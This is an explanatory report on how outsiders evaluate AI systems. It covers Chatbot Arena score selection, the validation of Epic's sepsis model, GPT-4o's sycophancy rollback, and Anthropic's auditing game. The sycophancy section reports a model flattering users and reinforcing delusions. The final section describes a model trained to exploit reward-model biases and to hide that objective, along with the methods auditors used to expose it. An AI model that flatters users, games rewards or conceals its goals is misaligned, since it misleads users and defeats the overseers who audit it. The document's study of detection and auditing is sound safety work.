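Suppose a company has 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1400, and measures each with a standard error of 10 points. Some will score above 1400 and some below by luck. The chance that all 27 errors are below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)^27, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single normally distributed error is. The largest error therefore has a median of 1.95 standard errors and a mean of almost exactly 2, so the company can expect its top version to score about 1420, 20 points above its true score.

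The gain grows quickly at first and then slowly, from about 6 points for the best of 2 versions to 15 for the best of 10 and 22 for the best of 50. Singh and colleagues approximate it as √(2 ln *N*) standard errors for *N* versions, which overestimates the gain when *N* is this small and would give 26 points for 27 versions.

Scoring the winner on new votes alone removes the bias. The company picked that version because its errors were favourable, but the errors in new votes are unrelated to that choice, so they average out to zero and the new score should be about 1400. If the site adds the new votes to the old ones, the bias shrinks more slowly. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 7.5 of the 20 points would remain.

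An evaluator cannot determine from fresh votes how many versions the company tried. A published score of 1420 could belong to a single version whose true score is 1420, or to the best of 27 versions whose true scores are all 1400. With enough fresh votes, an evaluator could tell which true score was right. But a drop of 20 points or more would happen about 2% of the time with one version, 11% with five and 46% with 27, so it would be some evidence of selection but would not show how many versions there were. An evaluator who had only the published score could not detect the drop.

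Real versions also differ in quality, so only part of the gain comes from luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best should score about 45 points above the average version. Luck accounts for one fifth of that lead (10² out of 20² + 10²), so the lead would shrink by about 9 points if the version were scored again on fresh votes. The other 36 points would remain because the chosen version is better at winning votes.

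Luck of this size cannot explain Maverick's fall from 2nd place to 32nd. The released version did worse because it was a different model.

### The operators' reply

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves in March 2025. Without telling the operators, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In one of their simulations, a company that kept the best of 20 versions gained about 50 points. In another, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one that had submitted only one version.

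Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise.

Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. The simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that spread. Their paper is also inconsistent about the result, because a summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as fresh votes come in. By the calculation above, with an error of 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points, so the two sides hardly disagree about how large a gain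 luck alone can produce.

They disagree about the part of the gain that lasts. Arena argues that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is right if "better" means winning more votes. But a version can win votes with emoticons and long answers without being better at anything else, and a competitor who enters only one version doesn't get the same chance to learn what voters like.

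The evidence only partly supports the charge of favouritism. Arena says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had nine private models tested in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly in future that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues also found no private models from academic labs.

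### Unequal access to the votes and prompts

Testing more private versions also gives a company more data, because a company that serves its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to it. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. From leaderboard records covering 243 models, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model was in 34% of the battles that the script collected, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI passed 3.5%.

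Arena objected that open models make up 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of that dispute is about definitions, because the lower figure covers only models with fully open licences. Adding the 29.7% brings the paper's own total to 38.6%. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives companies that are already ahead more data to train on.

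This data can help a company because prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Training on Arena prompts is a mild form of contamination, even though the Arena has no fixed list of questions. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one small model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. Its win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly.

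Arena rightly pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not show that scores on the live site would rise as much. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without gaining any general knowledge, but it does not show that Meta or anyone else trained this way.

### What the Arena has changed

The operators fixed some of these problems within months. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while the official list named only 47. In July the site began to give more weight to battles between models that appear less often. In September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to label the score of any model that had been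 tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it received enough new votes after its public release. This addresses the problem that the best of many scores is partly due to luck, provided that readers wait until the label is removed.

Another rule, from Arena's April 2026 policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers what happened with Maverick. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The confirmation is a process claim, but outsiders can partly check it by comparing the two models' answers, as users did in April 2025.

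Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its score stabilizes. It does not require anyone to publish how many versions a company tried.

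## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals test a vendor's accuracy claim

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so a hospital that uses a predictive model can check its predictions against real outcomes instead of a benchmark. Several hospitals have done this with a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic Systems. Epic's medical record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

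Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. The original Epic sepsis model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a chatbot. It combines weighted items from a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

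Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone with the scores and the patients' outcomes could test this claim about the model's results, but *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) pointed out that Epic had published no validation study of its own.

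### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

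With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 181 patients, 22 with sepsis and 159 without, and miss the other 44 with sepsis. Doctors would have given 17 of the 22 timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves about 5 patients whose treatment the alert might have sped up, or one for every 38 alerts.

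Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* quotes Wong and colleagues' statement that they were the first to publish an independent validation of the model. They needed only black-box access to it, because the hospital already had the model's scores. The test also required access to the patients' records, which an evaluator without a partner hospital would not have had.

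### Epic's objections

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

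The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis. It could not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The first version had fixed coefficients, so adjusting the threshold would not change the ranking. The figure of 183 patients is correct and is the source of the 5 in 1,000 above, but finding them took 6,971 alerts.

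Epic had better evidence from a randomised study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients there received either standard care or care in which staff also saw the sepsis warning. Epic's Emily Barey said in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. A warning can evidently help even if the model behind it is mediocre, particularly when a hospital organises its staff to respond, as MetroHealth did. But a claim that the warning helps patients is different from a claim about the model's AUC, and results elsewhere have varied. Burgin and colleagues found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

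Differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more other illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan Medicine is a referral centre for complicated cases, so sepsis may have been harder to predict there than at the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

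### Two suspected faults in development

The low AUC revealed a problem, but to find its cause, outsiders needed to know how Epic had built the model. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan study, described two problems with the labels, the records of which patients had sepsis and when. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had therefore developed the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

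A model trained on those labels cannot learn about sepsis that doctors missed, and if doctors were slow to act, it learns the late time as the correct one. The developer's test cannot reveal these errors if it uses the same labels. The surgical ink in the skin cancer images caused the same problem because it was in both the training and the test data. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic's figures may have accurately measured something of little use to doctors.

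The other suspected fault was the choice of input variables. Barey said in the same 2021 interview that the model's 50 variables included medication orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the predictions of a model that uses the order as an input partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. In September 2021, the health news site STAT reported that the choice of variables might explain the model's poor results.

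This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information that exists only because someone already knows or suspects the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 12:55. If a test counts every score before 12:55, the model gets credit for a 40-minute warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

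Epic told reporters in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency", and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the company kept details of the model's accuracy and training on a customer website. Researchers at a hospital that had bought the model were therefore in a much better position to explain its errors than a member of the public, although they had descriptions of the training data rather than the data itself.

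### Testing for a leak from outside

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for the suspected leak by counting only the model's scores from before doctors had acted. If the model relied on doctors' suspicions, it should do worse on this test. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis, and identified when doctors first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

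| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the decline. A vendor could truthfully report 0.87 for a model that did no better than chance when a warning would be most useful.

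The decline could instead have occurred because the model has less data early in a stay. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's loss of 0.09 fairly measures the effect of having only early data, about 0.06 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost could be due to the leak. This split is rough, since a lack of data might not affect the two models equally. Still, it suggests that the leak was real and that much of the decline had another cause.

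Kamran and colleagues could do all this with the scores and the times of the orders, but they could not establish which inputs carried the leak. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they used only the scores from before the first blood culture. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so antibiotics may not have been the only source of the leak. To test this directly, they would have to retrain the model without each suspect input and see what changed, which would require Epic's training data and code.

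Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). Like the MetroHealth study, such results can help a hospital decide whether to use the alert, but they don't show whether the model had depended on doctors' orders.

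### The second version

By then Epic had already replaced the model with a second version, released in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes the main changes, based on company documents. Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the problems outsiders had identified, which is good evidence that the outsiders were right, though the changes don't amount to an admission. The earlier figures are therefore mostly out of date, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

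A team again led by Andrew Wong tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found internally. The old version's AUCs on the same patients were 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

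In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. Hiding the scores avoided a problem in the four-system study, where an alert could prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and so help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that the new version did not get significantly worse. However, the Sepsis-3 AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which fits poorly with that conclusion. A measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the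 mix of patients. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall was due to a leak.

Epic changed the type of model, the labels, the inputs and the training data together. Outsiders have only the combined result, so they cannot tell which of the original faults did the most damage. The company could have tested the changes one at a time.

False alarms remain common. In the four-system study, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't apply to some of the patients who fall ill fastest.

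The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Most of these studies use only each patient's highest score, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston and got an AUC of 0.86 per patient. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the version without local training, which may be why their hourly AUC is low. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for the same eight-hour window with a locally trained model.

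Good results for one version do not carry over to Epic's other products. Researchers tested Epic's separate model for children on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. The model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

Even the outsiders' outcome data depends partly on doctors' decisions. Sepsis-3, as the 2026 studies apply it, requires orders for both antibiotics and a culture, so a patient whom nobody treated for infection does not count as a case. The onset time it assigns may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model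 could predict that onset well and still alert doctors hours after they would have wanted to act. To test for this, hospitals would need experts to review patient records and judge when each patient should have been treated, including those whom no one treated at the time.

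## GPT-4o's flattery: a faulty reward that users noticed first

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within two days, users noticed that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. They could tell this just by chatting with it, whereas researchers needed thousands of patient records to expose the faults in Epic's sepsis model. OpenAI later attributed much of the problem to a change in the rewards it used in training, which users could not see.

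### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users started complaining at once. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version,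 which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but gave little detail, and Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described how the company trains and tests its updates and what had gone wrong with this one. Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

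### How a new reward can undo an old one

During RL, OpenAI scores each reply with several weighted reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could favour those answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

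An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 7 on the primary signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 8. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 6.4 to 5.6, and training makes frankness more likely. Once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.8 at 40%, for example.

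Now suppose that two changes each raise the thumbs signal's share by 10 points. A developer who tests either change alone will see nothing wrong, since at 30% the frank reply still leads by 6.1 to 5.9. The result reverses only when the changes are combined. OpenAI described something similar. Its improvements to memory, user feedback and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial when tested individually, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

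OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights, or the results of retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have shown how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which the teams that examined the update found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

### The warning before release

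OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The company's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before any user sees it, covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

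OpenAI then compared the candidates in an A/B test with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the new reward also used. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. Epic's tests of its sepsis model had the same weakness.

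The only warning came from expert testers, who talked to the model at length and judged how it came across. Some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against two sets of favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised that personality problems could block a future launch even when the A/B test looked good.

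The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, people at OpenAI noticed the fault before release, and users were the first to notice it afterward.

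### What outsiders could work out

Users could establish that the model's behaviour had changed and roughly when. Some also looked for the cause in the system prompt, the only part of the process that outsiders could obtain, and got it wrong. Willison compared the prompts from before and after Sunday's fix, both extracted from ChatGPT by a well-known jailbreaker. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", which seemed to be the cause, and an OpenAI employee had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

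An evaluator with only black-box access could have measured how much more the new version flattered people by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the replies. But the April version was available for only about four days, and outsiders cannot go back and measure it. They can keep testing a version only if OpenAI releases a fixed copy of it, called a dated snapshot, and the most recent one for GPT-4o is from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

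To trace sycophancy to a stage of training, evaluators need copies of the model from different stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of open models from before and after post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining). Researchers often count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. The paper argues that this count combines how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand, and that post-training changes the firmness far more. Even a sound comparison of this kind would show only that sycophancy arose in post-training, and evaluators would need access to the rewards to find out which one caused it.

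### Measuring flattery from outside

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured sycophancy and related behaviour in a later version of GPT-4o and in its successor, GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in conversations of 20 turns. The researchers ran 14 conversations with each GPT model in the ChatGPT interface and 14 with each through the API, the channel that software developers use, for a total of 56. Two research assistants graded each of the 1,120 replies for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

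In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The sample is small, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). The main results held with each grader's scores, including those of an AI grader.

The API gave different answers from the chat interface, even though OpenAI offers these versions for testing how the chat models behave. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 did somewhat better through the API. An evaluator who used only the API, as most do, would have overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

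In August 2025, an earlier test with the same prompts found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5 through the API. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI said that an update that month helped the model recognise users in distress, which may partly explain the change, but Kirgis and colleagues could see only that the behaviour had changed.

### Tracing the goblins

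A less serious fault shows what OpenAI's own staff can do with full access. In late April 2026, people noticed that the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI then published an explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

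The investigation had begun in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use had risen, but the rise did not seem alarming at first. The habit became much more common with GPT-5.4, and staff looked again.

| What staff did | What they needed | What they found |
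|---|---|---|
| Compared word use before and after GPT-5.1's launch | ChatGPT's replies to users | "Goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% |
| Split the mentions by personality setting | Replies with the user's settings | The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions |
| Compared rewards for replies to the same task with and without the creature words | RL outputs and their scores | The reward for the Nerdy style favoured the creature words in 76.2% of datasets |
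| Tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples from the training run | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both |
| Searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 | The training data | Many examples contained goblins or gremlins |

The second row means that Nerdy replies contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other replies did. The Nerdy prompt included a request for playful language, which alone might have explained the difference, but the comparison of rewards showed that training had also encouraged the habit. OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit spread to replies without it. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit because developers reuse a model's own replies as fine-tuning examples.

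Outsiders could have done rough versions of the first two steps by running the same prompts on different models and with the Nerdy setting on and off. The other three required training records. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so Codex needed its instruction about goblins.

### How far to trust a post-mortem

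These posts gave outsiders information about the development process that they could not have got by testing the models. But the developer decides which faults to explain and which evidence to publish. The goblin post is more convincing because it describes each step and gives figures. It still leaves out how much extra reward the creature words earned, and it reports no experiment in which OpenAI repeated the training without the Nerdy reward. A company also risks very little by being open about goblins. Sycophancy is more sensitive, and by November 2025 OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT.

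OpenAI's sycophancy post said that users were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". It did not mention that this was the version from late March, one of those that Altman had called too sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Readers learned this because employees talked to journalists, which is another way for information about the development process to get out, but evaluators can hardly plan on it.

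### How well the public detects faults

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, far more than any evaluator's sample, so even a rare fault would appear in some users' conversations. But users report a fault only if they recognise it. They could easily recognise the April flattery, which was frequent and crude, or a mention of goblins in an answer about software.

Milder flattery is much harder to recognise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,604 people got either sycophantic or critical responses about a personal conflict. People rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality and were just as likely to call the sycophantic model objective as the critical one. So *s* in the sampling formula, the fraction of cases that an observer recognises, can be low even with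 hundreds of millions of observers.

Users also seem to react more to a sudden change in sycophancy than to a steady level of it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant upward trend since 2024, yet this ordinary sycophancy has not forced rollbacks. An early sign of the problem with GPT-4o came from delighted users. When the March version began to draw people into intense conversations, some of them emailed Altman to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

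User reports can also be unreliable about dates. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Users tested ChatGPT sensibly, for example by proposing bad business ideas or putting the same question to a rival chatbot. But one user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the flattery on versions after May.

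Some harms are hidden because they happen in private conversations. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. At first OpenAI did not search conversations for signs of distress. It later analysed a sample and estimated, as no individual user could have, that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

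Public detection also comes too late to protect the first users, and it works only when the symptoms are visible. A reward mistakenly applied to a model's chain of thought may cause nothing that users would recognise as a fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune (2025) that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only where it is obvious. If so, users would stop complaining even though the model still flattered them.

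## An experiment with a planted flaw: finding a model's hidden objective

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, because only the company had the training records. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model on purpose and asking auditors who haven't been told about the flaw to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often auditors succeed and compare auditors with different access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential experiment of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

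### How Anthropic planted the objective

The planted flaw imitated a common form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the biases of a reward model. A reward model is a grader that predicts how much people would like a reply. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models whether or not this helped the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught it that reward models had 52 biases, all of them invented. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense.

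Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training in three stages on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In the first stage, the model trains on documents that describe invented biases in reward models, much as it might encounter them in pretraining. The second stage favours replies that exploit these biases. The third trains the model against an automated interrogator until it stops revealing its objective. One of the invented biases, that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit to flaws in training, is consistent with this concealment.

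A model trained this way might have picked up dozens of separate habits instead of a general objective. To test this, both teams held back five biases, which the documents described but the second stage never rewarded. In the replication, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of these five and for five of the rewarded biases, and had another model judge the replies. The second stage made the model exploit both groups of biases more often. Separately rewarded habits could not explain the increase for the held-back biases, so the model had apparently learned to do whatever it had read that graders like.

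### Three teams found it and one did not

Four teams then investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and the fourth had only the API. VentureBeat reports that the first three teams all found the objective, while the API team failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team of people a few days.

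Anyone who asked the model for enough recipes might notice the chocolate, but to win, a team had to work out the objective that connected the chocolate to the model's other odd habits.

Auditors tried three kinds of method. The simplest is behavioural probing, which means talking to the model and looking for patterns in its replies. Direct questions were of little use after the third stage of training, but that stage had covered only the assistant's side of a conversation. When an auditor made the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. An auditor could also start a text about an assistant with strange habits and let the model finish it. In the original experiment, 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second revealed information about the biases. By the sampling formula, about 250 samples of the first or 25 of the second would give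 a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample. Neither technique requires access to the weights, but both require an interface that lets the auditor choose whose words the model writes, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

The second method is to search the training data. A semantic search finds passages on a given subject even if their wording differs from the query, so an auditor puzzled by the chocolate could search for text about chocolate in recipes and find a document that described the bias.

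An auditor who has the weights can also study the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits these activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The auditor looks for features that are active on text with no obvious connection to their subject. Anthropic's researchers found features related to the hidden objective that were active even when the model was answering innocuous questions.

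### Was it the access that mattered?

Four teams are too few to settle whether access made the difference. If it made none and one team was going to fail anyway, perhaps because its members were less skilled or less lucky, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. And because the successful teams all had both weights and data, the result cannot show which of the two they needed.

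Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would find the objective. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to finding it. These results are better evidence that access matters than the result from four human teams, but the success rates may be too high because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents.

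Later work suggests that an auditor with the right tools does not always need the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction requires a description that contains more information. Agents that could read these descriptions sometimes uncovered a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data.

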